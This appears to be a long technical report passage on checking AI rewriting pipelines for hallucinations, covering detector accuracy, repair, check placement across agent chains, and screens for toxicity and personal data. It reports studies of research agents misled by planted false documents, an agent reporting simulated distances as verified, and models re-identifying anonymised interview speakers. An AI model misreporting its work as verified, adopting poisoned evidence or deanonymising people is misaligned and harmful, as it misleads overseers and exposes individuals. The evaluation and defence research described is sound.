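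A small model can do well with better training. In tests by Si and colleagues, FaithLens, an eight-billion-parameter model that explains its verdicts, averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4 on 12 test sets, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck. Macro-F1 combines detection rate and precision for both supported and unsupported claims. Running 1,200 checks cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. The F1 scores are higher than the 80% above partly because the measure differs and partly because Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the benchmark. Earlier researchers had found that 9.1% of the original items were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label.

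The errors that detectors miss are often single wrong details in otherwise correct summaries. When Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents read some of the cases that one model had missed, the errors included two sides swapped, a wrong time or quantity, and a writer not named in the article. False alarms were typically fair paraphrases or claims containing a trivial detail that was not in the document. On one dataset of answers to specialist questions, all the leading detectors scored about 60%.

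Teams should test a detector on errors their own rewriter has made. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained detectors on several benchmarks. The F1 score was 99.6% where a model had produced hallucinations on request, but only 66% to 69% where they had occurred naturally. A detector that finds every planted error may therefore miss many real ones.

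### Who does the checking

Using the rewriter's own model as the checker is convenient, but the checker is likely to repeat some of the rewriter's mistakes. If the model misreads an ambiguous sentence while rewriting, it may misread it the same way while checking. If it repeated a third of its misreadings, a detector that otherwise catches 80% of errors would catch only 53%. The one-third is a guess, and the real share will depend on the model and the text. In Tamber and colleagues' comparison of judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash was lenient with its own outputs, but also with those of other models.

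Different models make different mistakes. Jev and GPT-6 Astra disagreed on 75 of the 495 claims, and Jev was right on 41 of them. When two of GauntletScore's models, from different providers, both confidently judged a claim supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, but such agreement covered only a fifth of the claims, presumably the easy ones. A vote among more models isn't always better than a single good judge. On the hard summaries, a majority vote of three models scored 80.7%, while o3-mini alone scored 84.0%.

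The instructions given to a reviewing model can affect the result more than the choice of model. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI-written clinical notes, used models to review a long list of possible errors. Under a strict instruction to reject any possible error it could defensibly reject, one model upheld 9.3% of a sample. The same model upheld 79.0% under a lenient instruction, with the same evidence and settings. Adding a second family of models and a tiebreak under the strict instruction changed the result by one percentage point.

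Two clinicians who didn't know the models' verdicts agreed with 32 of 33 findings the strict review had upheld. They also judged all 13 rejected findings they saw to be real errors, although the researchers had picked those from the more important rejections. A strict reviewer can therefore be right about nearly everything it flags and still let serious errors through. Teams should write down what counts as an error and test the review instruction on examples that people have already judged.

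People also miss errors, as the WMT annotators did. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two people re-examine summaries on which two models and the original human labels didn't all agree. Where both models contradicted the label, the final decision matched the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. The reviewers had seen the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. The two reviewers, working independently, agreed on 83% to 88% of the disputed summaries, so even careful people won't settle every case.

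Human reviewers may be most useful for catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. Models are much worse at catching omissions than additions, so a reviewer with limited time could leave most of the sentence-by-sentence comparison to a detector and read the source for anything missing from the rewrite.

### Flags in a brief of 40 claims

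With a rewriter that spoils 2% of claims, about 45% of 40-claim briefs come out clean. Now add a detector that catches 80% of the spoiled claims, and suppose that someone repairs every one it catches. A claim stays wrong only if the rewriter spoils it and the detector misses it, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004. The chance of a clean brief becomes

0.996^40 ≈ 0.85

The detector also flags some sound claims. If its false alarm rate is 5%, the average brief has

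- 40 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.64 real catches
- 40 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 1.96 false alarms

Only about a quarter of the flags are real, because sound claims outnumber spoiled ones by 49 to 1. At GauntletScore's measured rates, each brief would get about seven false alarms, and one flag in 12 would be real. The benchmark contains many borderline cases, so a detector might do better on ordinary text, but a team should measure its performance there before relying on it. If a detector catches 80% of spoiled claims, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1.6% for half its flags to be real.

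As the rewriter makes fewer errors, each flag is less likely to be correct. If the rewriter introduces errors into only 0.3% of claims, fewer than one flag in 20 marks a real error at the 5% false alarm rate. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong will start to approve flagged claims without checking them.

One remedy is to act only when two detectors agree. If their mistakes were independent, false alarms would fall from about two per brief to 0.1, and 84% of the remaining flags would be correct. The detection rate would also fall, from 80% to 64%, and the share of clean briefs would drop from 85% to 75%. In practice, detectors share some mistakes, so false alarms would fall by less.

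The number of flags also indicates how badly a brief is damaged. In the clustered example, a large failure spoiled ten claims in one brief. With the 80% and 5% rates, such a brief would get nine or ten flags on average, and a clean one would get two. If the detector's mistakes are independent, about 99% of the badly damaged briefs and 1% of the clean ones would get six or more flags. A brief with that many flags is probably not worth repairing sentence by sentence.

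### Repairing the text

A correction is another rewrite, so it can introduce new errors. Early methods differed in how much they rewrote. RARR (Gao et al., 2023) writes questions about a finished text, searches for evidence, and edits only where the evidence disagrees. Its evaluation measured both how much of the original text was preserved and how much of the text had support. In Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala et al.), a model drafts an answer, writes and answers questions to test it, and then rewrites the whole answer. In one variant, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, which makes it less likely to repeat the draft's mistakes. Both methods mainly addressed errors from a model's memory, whereas a rewriting pipeline already has the reference text.

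Vectara's *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes a model that receives the reference text and the finished summary, and is meant to change only the unsupported parts of the summary. After correction, more summaries passed HHEM, Vectara's own hallucination detector, especially those from models that had hallucinated often, and most of the wording stayed the same. But some of the corrected summaries may still contain errors that HHEM doesn't detect.

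The failures it lists show that a repair can correct only part of an error. For the film *Easy A*, the reference text gave only the genre, director, writer and cast. A weak model had invented a plot in which a student joins a dating website after her boyfriend leaves her. The repair removed the boyfriend but kept the website, which the reference text didn't support either. According to Vectara, the correcting model tended to make small edits and did badly when a summary needed large ones.

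The table shows how much repair quality matters for the 40-claim brief, assuming a model rewords every flagged claim, including the false alarms.

| What happens after the check | Clean briefs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| Every real error caught is fixed and sound claims stay as they were | 85% |
| The repair leaves or makes an error in 2% of flagged claims | 81% |
| The repair leaves or makes an error in 20% of flagged claims | 50% |
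| The rewriter writes the whole brief again, with no further check | 45% |

A 20% failure rate cancels most of the benefit, mainly because three quarters of the flagged claims were already sound. So confirming each flag before changing anything matters as much as having a good repair model.

Regenerating the whole brief can introduce an error into any claim. A team could keep generating briefs until one has no flags, but with a 5% false alarm rate only about 7% of briefs would pass, so it would need about 15 attempts on average. Of the accepted briefs, 84% would be free of errors, slightly fewer than with good local repair. Regeneration makes more sense after a large failure, when most of the text needs replacing, or for a short output such as a news alert.

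More recent results also favour small, specific corrections. The strong models that Rao and colleagues tested could fix dead links because a program had identified each one. Marturi and Elwazzan tried broader rewriting, as did Fan and colleagues, and it had worse side effects, including lost simplification and new unmatched numbers.

### When to recheck and when to stop

A repaired sentence needs a new check, but repeating repair and check until the sentence passes risks accepting a false claim. Suppose a model can't fix a claim and keeps producing wrong versions, each with a 20% chance of passing the check. After three attempts, there is a 49% chance that at least one has passed. The detector's verdicts can also change when the same check is repeated. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reports that 10% to 14% of verdicts changed when its original claim-checking requests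 were rerun. A flag that disappears on a second run is therefore weak evidence that the claim is sound.

A workable rule sets a limit in advance:

1. Confirm the flag with a different model or a person, who should see the claim beside the relevant source passage. If the claim is sound, leave its wording alone.
2. Have a model rewrite only the faulty sentence, with the source passage in its prompt, and let code insert the result.
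3. Check the new sentence, the sentences on either side, and any others that mention the same fact. Repeat the exact comparisons on the whole text, and make sure that everything important in the old sentence is still there.
4. If the sentence fails again, stop rewriting it. Quote the source if the reader needs the fact, and remove the claim if the reader doesn't.
5. If the first check raised many flags, discard the output. Use another model or a more restrictive design, or give the text to a person.

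One repair attempt is a cautious limit. The pipeline in *Simulate, record, verify* allowed two, but its program could check each result against a structured record, so a wrong version was much less likely to pass by chance.

Deleting a garbled warning can mislead readers as badly as the original error. The checker should look up what the faulty sentence was meant to convey. If it was a condition, a warning or a negative result, the checker should quote the original wording. In a pipeline with several agents, the corrected sentence also has to replace every stored copy of the old one, or a later agent may reintroduce the error.

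## Placing checks in a chain of agents

A team that uses several agents in a pipeline can check the text at several points. To turn fifty reports into a brief, one agent might take notes, a second compare the figures, a third write the text and a fourth edit it. The team could check the notes, everything that one agent passes to the next, the finished brief, or some combination. Each check takes time and money, so most teams have to choose which ones to run.

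### What a check can catch at each point

Suppose the note-taker misreads the waterworks report and writes down 41 leaks in 2025 instead of 14. A checker can catch this in the notes by comparing one number with one sentence of the report. The next agent compares the 41 with the 9 leaks of 2024 and reports that leaks more than quadrupled. The writer then drops both numbers and calls the network "close to failure". A checker at this stage has to work out which figures the phrase is based on before looking them up. An early check also keeps later agents from wasting effort on a false lead.

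A hand-off check compares what an agent produced with what it received, before the next agent uses it. It can catch a new error after a single step, wherever in the chain it arises, and it shows which agent needs fixing. But the number of checks grows with the number of agents, and each check adds delay and false alarms.

Only a final check examines the words the reader will see. In AI-Q's reports, the last agent introduced most citation errors, so no check at an earlier hand-off could have caught them. The end-to-end argument from network design supports placing the check at the end for the same reason.

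Errors add up over the steps of a chain, as they do over the claims in a brief. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a proposal for building systems out of many small models, concludes from this that designers should concentrate checks on the early steps and insert a correcting check every few steps. Regular correcting checks can keep the error rate bounded however long the chain becomes, provided they remove more errors than they introduce. But the accumulation of errors doesn't justify favoring early steps, because a step's position has no effect on the total. That rule needs a further premise, such as that errors become harder to catch as they move down the chain.

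### The Hallucination Snowball

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested that premise on a chain of four agents that analyses company finances. A researcher, the only agent with access to the company's official filings, extracts figures from them. An analyst calculates growth rates and ratios from those figures, a writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency.

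The test used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a public collection with known answers. After the researcher had finished, a program altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In one illustration, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes the rise to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

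Singh and Pawar used two tools to look for the errors in each agent's output. GPT-4o had no access to the filings, so it could only judge whether a figure looked suspicious. A separate program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Text examined | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the program | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
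| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

For both tools, the biggest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations, and the reviewer's step made little difference. A stronger model would help, but only up to a point. Of five models that judged the researcher's figures without the filings, the best caught 87.0% of the errors and the worst 51.4%. A model can often tell that a percentage is implausible, but a cost figure that is 13% too high looks normal for a large company.

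The last experiment compared different placements of the checks in a version of the chain that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One design had no checks. In another, the number-comparing program ran once, after the reviewer. In a third, it ran at each of the three hand-offs and attached the correct figure to any number it flagged.

| | No check | Final check | Hand-off checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
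| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The first hand-off check flagged 75.4% of the errors, and all three together flagged 76.9%, or 266 errors. False alarms were very rare. But in 87 of the 266 cases, a later agent removed the wrong number without using the correction beside it, which left a gap in the analysis. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality score to these gaps. They advise teams to place the first check directly after the first agent, and they consider the check before the reviewer too expensive for a tight budget.

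### A final check that could not correct anything

The gap between 58.4% and 16.2% may not be due only to where the checks were placed, because the two designs also differed in what happened after an error was found. The hand-off checks sent corrections to the next agent. The final check only recorded errors, because no agent came after it to fix them. Since it couldn't change the report, its 2.3-point advantage over the unchecked chain is presumably variation between runs. The same variation presumably explains the difference between these two designs' quality scores, 4.16 and 4.44, so it is also uncertain how much the hand-off checks lowered quality.

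A final check that could repair errors would probably have done much better. In the detection experiment, the program still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's text. If it caught the same share of the 60.7% that survived in the unchecked chain, and someone repaired every error it caught, about 20% of the planted errors would remain. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models, but it is much closer to 16.2% than to 58.4%.

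The case against the last hand-off check also rests on a doubtful number. That check flagged 10.7% of the errors, and Singh and Pawar infer that nearly 90% had become unrecoverable by then. But the 10.7% is a share of all 346 errors, and only 85 of those (24.6%) were still in the writer's text. The check therefore flagged about 37 of the 85 errors it could have found.

Some of the decline in the first table may have the same cause. Even in the unchecked chain, about four in ten of the altered numbers were missing from the final report, and neither tool can flag a number that isn't there. But the report may still contain a false growth rate calculated from a missing number, so counting the altered numbers that remain can also miss errors.

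The experiment's most important limit is that it can't show how many errors the writer and the reviewer add themselves, because every error entered directly after the first agent. No hand-off check came after the reviewer, so any mistake the reviewer made would have reached the reader, even in the design with the best score.

The checking program also had an answer key to compare each number with, which few pipelines have. A working pipeline would first have to find the right figure in the filings. Singh and Pawar tested only errors in numbers. They didn't test changes below 5%, which a program that tolerates rounding could easily let through.

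An early check is still worthwhile for errors that start early. The program's detection rate fell by almost 19 points after a single step, and an early correction reaches every later agent.

### Where errors enter long runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked at how many errors start early in real failures instead of planted ones. They collected 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions. A model read each log in full and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure.

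In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the median error entered 18% of the way through. The visible failure typically came after another 67% of the run. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the errors, and fabricated facts or results for 26%.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that its distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

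An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response removed the error completely. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the error came back in another form. Similarly, agents in the finance chain ignored the corrections. A hand-off check should therefore replace the faulty text, because a warning attached to it may have no effect.

The sample makes agents look worse at recovering from errors than they are, because it leaves out successful runs, which would include most of those in which an agent caught its error and recovered. A model also made the annotations, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far people would agree with it. A partial test is encouraging, because in 59% of the 88 runs the model's starting point was within one step of the mistake that people had earlier labelled as decisive.

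Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have reached each error. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored would have covered 74% of the runs. Rechecking beliefs against the outside world would have covered 43%, and keeping a source for every stored fact 38%. Going back to a saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because the fault lay in a plan or an instruction that the agents would have followed again. Nobody reran the agents with any of these controls, so the percentages show how often a control could have reached the error, which is more often than it would have prevented it.

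In 25 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the run, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Checks on the hand-offs between agents could have approved everything up to that point, and only a check on the final answer could have caught this failure.

### False documents that arrive late

False information can also enter a run long after the first check. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues planted false documents in the search results of research agents and counted how many final reports endorsed the false conclusion. They tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each, on 100 research tasks. Without planted documents, no report reached the false conclusion.

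The share of reports that adopted the documents' conclusion depended on when the documents appeared. It was 40.5% when they appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they appeared in later searches, and 85.5% when they appeared only in the last results before the agents wrote the report. In the first two cases, further research probably gave the agents a chance to find something better. An early check would have finished before the most damaging documents arrived, so a pipeline that keeps searching has to check new evidence whenever it comes in.

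Zhu and colleagues then tried two defences on DeerFlow. Before the research began, they added an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it. After the research, a second agent using the same model searched for evidence on each claim in the report, and corrected, qualified or removed claims that the evidence didn't support.

| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
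|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
| Check after the research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Each range covers the three models. The combination worked best for two of them, but for the third, Intern-S1-Pro, it left 62% of reports with the false conclusion, compared with 57% for the instruction alone and 58% for the later check alone. With 100 tasks, a gap that small could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the second agent searched the same contaminated collection and found the false documents again. A report that relies on such a document can be faithful to everything the agents read, so a final check needs a source the team has good reason to trust.

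The study didn't test a real input check, because the instruction given before the research was only a request to be careful. There is a hint that a real check might work better. Five models had examined each planted document individually and classified it as misleading, and three of those models later accepted the false conclusions. The researchers had discarded every document that any of the five accepted, so this result can't be used to estimate detection rates in general. But a model can evidently reject a document when its only task is to check it, and still rely on the same document when it writes a report.

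### Accountable hand-offs

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) compares two ways of passing work along a chain of three agents. A planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and solves the task, and a critic reviews the result. In the simple version, each agent passes on only its answer. In the accountable version, the agents have clear roles and hand off work in a fixed format, and the system saves each agent's output. Comparing these outputs with the correct answers shows which agent introduced an error and which one repaired it.

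Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of multiple-choice questions, for a total of 24 comparisons. The accountable version was more accurate in 17, less accurate in five and equally accurate in two. Its accuracy was more than five percentage points higher in eight comparisons and differed by less than four points in the other 16.

The largest gain, from 61.4% to 97.6%, came from a chain of three Claude agents on programming questions. Checking at the hand-offs probably contributed little. Claude answered 46% of the questions wrongly when it worked alone but only 3.9% as the planner, so most of the improvement came before the first hand-off. This may be because the planner had clearer instructions or because a program could read its answers more reliably.

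Later agents contributed more on a set of standardised exam questions. GPT-4o was wrong 40.5% of the time as a planner, but the two chains that started with it gave wrong final answers 22.8% and 9.1% of the time.

An agent that repairs some answers can also spoil others. As an executor, Claude repaired 10.0% of answers and spoiled 0.25%. As a critic, it repaired 3.0% and spoiled 1.9%. A team should therefore test a checking model in the position where it will work.

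The accountable chains cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the median delay rose from about two seconds in the lightest set-ups to 20 or more in the heaviest. They were little more accurate than the best model working alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself scored 92.4%, 99.2% and 84.5% on the three sets, and three Gemini agents in an accountable chain scored 93.5%, 99.2% and 85.2%. Multiple-choice answers are also much easier to pass on unchanged than research notes, and a working pipeline has no answer key for identifying which agent caused an error.

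Hand-off checks may work better when the system sets requirements for each piece of work in advance. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a planner divides a task into parts and writes a test for each part, in code or in words. The method beat the next-best system by up to 9.8% on a set of olympiad problems and by up to 4.05% on hard programming tasks.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, used a similar idea to keep a user's requirements from getting lost between agents. The first agent copies each requirement word for word and adds a rule that a program can test. At the end, the program checks the chain's decision against the whole list. On identical runs of a small Qwen model, the program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, and a language model acting as checker caught 59.0%. The program missed the rest because of mistakes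 in the first agent's list, and it missed none when the researchers supplied a perfect list, so the list needs its own check. The tasks were artificial, with requirements about numerical settings, and ordinary prose seldom allows such exact tests.

### Review before acceptance

Unlike the finance experiment, work on coding agents has tested a late check whose findings lead to repairs. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to an agent, using seven models. The table shows average results on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on the command line.

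| Added check | Gain in tasks solved | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 1.2–3.3 points | 1.03–1.08 times |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5–5.4 points | 0.90–1.12 times |
| Agent rechecks its own work at the end | 0.7–6.0 points | up to 1.76 times |
| Separate critic reviews the finished work | 5.9–9.5 points | 1.13–1.25 times |

The critic, which ran last, helped most. It was a fairly cheap model that started without the agent's earlier context, tested the result, and reported any faults to the agent to fix. In one case, an agent had tested its own search pattern and declared the task finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the network address, which the pattern missed, and the agent then fixed the pattern.

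Repeating the review brought smaller and smaller gains. In one design, a second round raised the share of solved tasks from 62.7% to 65.6%, and four rounds raised it only to 66.1%.

A critic of code can run the program and show that it fails, which is stronger evidence than a reviewer of prose can usually offer. These experiments also added a critic to a single agent, not to a chain of agents. They are therefore good evidence that a late check can be worth having if its findings are acted on, but a poor guide to how much it would improve a written brief.

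### Comparing the designs

None of these studies compared an input check, a final check and both together under equal conditions, but we can compare them with a simple calculation. Suppose that 5% of claims are wrong at first, the input check catches and repairs 90% of them, the rewriter introduces errors into 2% of the correct claims it receives, and the final check catches and repairs 80% of the wrong claims it can see. Suppose also that the rewriter never corrects a wrong claim by chance, the checks leave correct claims unchanged, and each check's misses are independent of everything else.

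If e is the share of wrong claims that the rewriter receives, the share that is wrong after rewriting is

e + (1 − e) × 0.02

With the input check, e is 0.5%, so about 2.5% of claims are wrong after rewriting. A final check against the source then leaves a fifth of those errors in the text.

| Design | Claims wrong in the end | 40-claim briefs without an error |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 6.9% | 6% |
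| Input check only | 2.5% | 36% |
| Perfect input check only | 2.0% | 45% |
| Final check only, against the source | 1.4% | 57% |
| Input check, then final check against the checked input | 0.9% | 70% |
| Input check, then final check against the source | 0.5% | 82% |

A final check that misses a fifth of all errors leaves fewer errors than a perfect input check, because it covers both inherited errors and the rewriter's own. Adding the input check cuts the remaining errors by almost two thirds. If the final check compares the output only with the checked input, it misses the inherited 0.5%, and the total error rate rises to 0.9%.

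The input check alone leaves fewer errors than the final check alone if the rewriter spoils fewer than about 0.6% of claims. At 0.3%, a rate that the best summariser on Vectara's test may have reached, the input check leaves an error rate of 0.8% and the final check 1.1%. The input check also leaves fewer errors if they are so hard to recognise by the end of the chain that the final check catches fewer than about 64% of them. The number-comparing program in the finance chain caught only slightly more than that, 67.1%, at that stage.

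Long chains favour checks along the way. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, analyse a chain in which each step spoils a share g of its work and a check catches a share ρ of the errors in what the step receives. If m is the share of errors in the input, the share in the output is

g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ)m

After many steps, this settles at

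g / (g + ρ − gρ)

Without checks, ρ is zero and everything eventually becomes wrong. With perfect checks, the share of errors settles at g, the share that the last step adds. Anand and Singh tested the formulas on simulated chains, so their results confirm the mathematics but don't show how real agents behave.

These results come from applying the same arithmetic to ten rewriters in a row, each with a 2% error rate. The text again starts with 5% of claims wrong, and every check catches 80% of the wrong claims.

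| Design | Claims wrong after ten rewrites |
|---|---|
| No check | 22% |
| Final check only | 4.5% |
| Check before every rewriter | 2.5% |
| Check before every rewriter and at the end | 0.5% |

A single final check would have to catch about 89% of the errors to match the ten earlier checks. But a team with enough money for ten checks might do better to shorten the chain.

### When checks fail together

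The 0.5% figure for both checks assumes that their misses are independent, which is too optimistic if they share a model or rely on the same faulty evidence. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that agents that share a wrong source may all repeat its error, so a large majority among them can reflect a single mistake. In the worst case, the final check misses every error that the input check missed, and 0.9% of claims are wrong, the same share as if the final check had not used the source.

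It may be even less safe to assume that a check repairs the errors it catches. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied models that changed their answers to mathematics and science questions, either after seeing other models' answers or after reviewing their own. The new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the task. The original answer was almost always wrong, so the models were right to change it even when they failed to correct it.

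Those models had no reference text, and they worked with little or no extended reasoning on questions that many of them found hard. A checker given the right passage should do far better. But if the final check detects 80% of errors and half the repairs fail, the two checks together leave 1.5% of claims wrong instead of 0.5%. Deleting the claims that nobody can repair would bring the figure back to about 0.5%, but would cause some omissions.

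### Costs and stakes

Anand and Singh also give a rule for when a check is worth its cost. With κ for the cost of checking an item and λ for the cost of an error that gets through, checking a step's input pays if

κ ≤ λ(1 − g)mρ

If 5% of the input's claims are wrong, the check catches 90% of them, and the rewriter spoils 2% of claims, the right-hand side is about 0.044λ, so the check is worthwhile if it costs less than 4.4% of what an error costs. That check leaves 0.5% of claims wrong, so a second check of the same quality in the same place is worth only a tenth as much.

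Suppose either check costs $10 per 40-claim brief. Adding a final check to a pipeline that already has an input check prevents about 0.8 errors per brief, at about $13 per error. Adding an input check to a pipeline that already has a final check prevents about 0.35, at about $28 per error. Paying $28 to prevent an error may be too much for summaries that only help an analyst decide what to read, but it is cheap for a patient leaflet.

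Reusing a checked input makes the input check cheaper per error prevented. If the same input goes into 14 summaries and translations, the input check costs about $2 for each error it prevents, while the final check has to run on every output.

A check at the end of the chain comes too late if an agent has already sent an email, paid an invoice or skipped a search because of a false claim. Even a short chain needs a hand-off check before such a step. Singh and Pawar also recommend checking before a system merges the work of parallel agents and before it writes to shared memory, because an error stored there will reach every agent that later reads it.

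## Screening for harmful content, private data and hidden instructions

Many pipelines also run security *screens*, which check text for harmful content, personal data, or commands planted for a model to follow. Like an accuracy check, a screen on the rewriter's input certifies the output only if the preservation condition holds.

A long-standing rule in programming is to convert data to its final form before checking it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that do these steps in the wrong order. For example, a program that should open files only in a folder called "safe_dir" might check that the requested path begins with that name, then work out which location the path leads to. But a path can include a step back up to the parent folder, so it can begin in "safe_dir" and end outside it. The program should work out the location first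 and then check it. OpenSSF's *CWE-180*, a page in a guide to secure coding, recommends the same order. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, because the second decoding can introduce dangerous content after the check.

A rewriter also converts its input, so each further rewrite is like another decoding. A program can compute a path's final form before opening it, but the final text doesn't exist until the last rewriter has run. A pipeline therefore has to screen that rewriter's output to follow the rule.

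### Toxic wording added in translation

Machine translation can add insults that were not in the original text. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used Meta's NLLB model to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences came from HolisticBias, a collection that combines templates with nearly 600 descriptions of people to produce sentences such as "I am a disabled parent." They looked for toxic wording using lists of insults, obscenities and slurs in each language.

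None of the English sentences contained a listed word, so an input screen using that list would have passed them all. After translation, between 0% and 5% contained one, depending on the language. The rate was at least 1% in only 13 languages, but even 1% would be about 4,700 sentences per language.

Some of the toxic words were hallucinations. In translating "I love being chubby" into French, the model added an obscenity with no counterpart in the English. Others were mistranslations, as when "gangly" became an insult in Catalan. The toxicity rate for a language barely correlated with the model's general translation quality in that language (−0.06), so a good quality score can't replace screening for toxic words.

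Word lists flag words that are offensive only in some contexts, and they miss hatred expressed in ordinary words, as in some of the English templates. The researchers also excluded languages with rates above 5%, because they attributed those rates to faulty lists, so the upper limit is partly a result of that choice.

Later studies report lower maximums. In *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024), added toxicity reached 1.7% by one detector and 2.3% by another. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports rates between 0.04% and 1.10% for four systems, averaged over 207 languages. Easier sentences and a different detector explain much of the drop, since one of the four systems was an NLLB model about the same size as the one from 2022, and its rate for translations out of English was only 0.07%. The researchers warn that their test sentences may rarely provoke toxic translations.

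Screening a translation helps remove toxicity that the translation model added, which an input screen could not detect. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that looks for toxicity in the output that was absent from the input, then corrects it. The program removed roughly 25% to 95% of the added toxicity, depending on the material, without lowering translation quality.

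Many languages lack a good toxicity detector. One option is to translate the text into English and screen the translation. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), this outperformed the best available detector for the original language in 13 of 16 languages when no detector had been trained on the same kind of text, but in only three of seven when one had. It also worked less well where translation was poor, which is where toxic mistranslations are a particular worry. Like back-translation, it can hide an error, because a Catalan insult might become a polite word in English.

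### Details that identify a person without a name

A name filter can remove "Dana Ortiz" from an interview but leave in everything else that points to her. Suppose Ortiz says early on that she is a nurse at an island's only hospital, later that she has twins, and near the end that she once rowed for her country. A summary might call her "a former international rower with twins who nurses at the island's only hospital". The summary adds no facts, but it puts the identifying details into one sentence that anyone can search for.

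Comparing the removal of personal data before and after summarising directly tests input checks against output checks. Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024) tried both orders in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, using medical records and refugee court cases to which they had added invented names, dates and other personal details. A model did both the anonymising and the summarising. The table shows the share of summaries that still contained personal data.

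| Model and material | Anonymised before summarising | Anonymised after summarising |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, court cases | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, court cases | 70% | 67% |
| DeepSeek, medical records | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, medical records | 84% | 75% |
| Llama 70B, medical records | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen 14B, medical records | 86% | 99% |

Anonymising afterwards was usually better, but two of the models did worse that way on medical records. A team should therefore test both orders with its own model, or anonymise at both points, which the study didn't try.

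These percentages come from GPT-4o, which searched the summaries for personal data and missed some pronouns that revealed a person's sex. When people reviewed the summaries that two of the most private set-ups wrote for 100 documents, they found personal data from the source in only five cases.

Removing every name from a text can still leave enough detail to identify the person. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how often models can do this. They generated 822 interviews based on public information about real people and asked models, most of them with web search, to name the speaker. The five best set-ups each named 47% to 48% of the speakers. Wen and Li then masked names and similar identifiers in a sample of interviews whose speakers models had already identified. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them.

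An instruction to respect privacy cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%. But 58% of the responses that withheld the name still described the person's distinguishing details, and in 37% of cases the model had found the name in its searches. A screen that checked only for names would pass all of these responses.

The people in the test had posted links to their own websites, so they were easier to find than most. Wen and Li could verify a match for only 43 of 1,250 real anonymised interviews (3.4%), though the true number may be higher because nobody has published the speakers' identities. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) also reports identifying pseudonymous people from ordinary text with high precision, which would take a human investigator hours.

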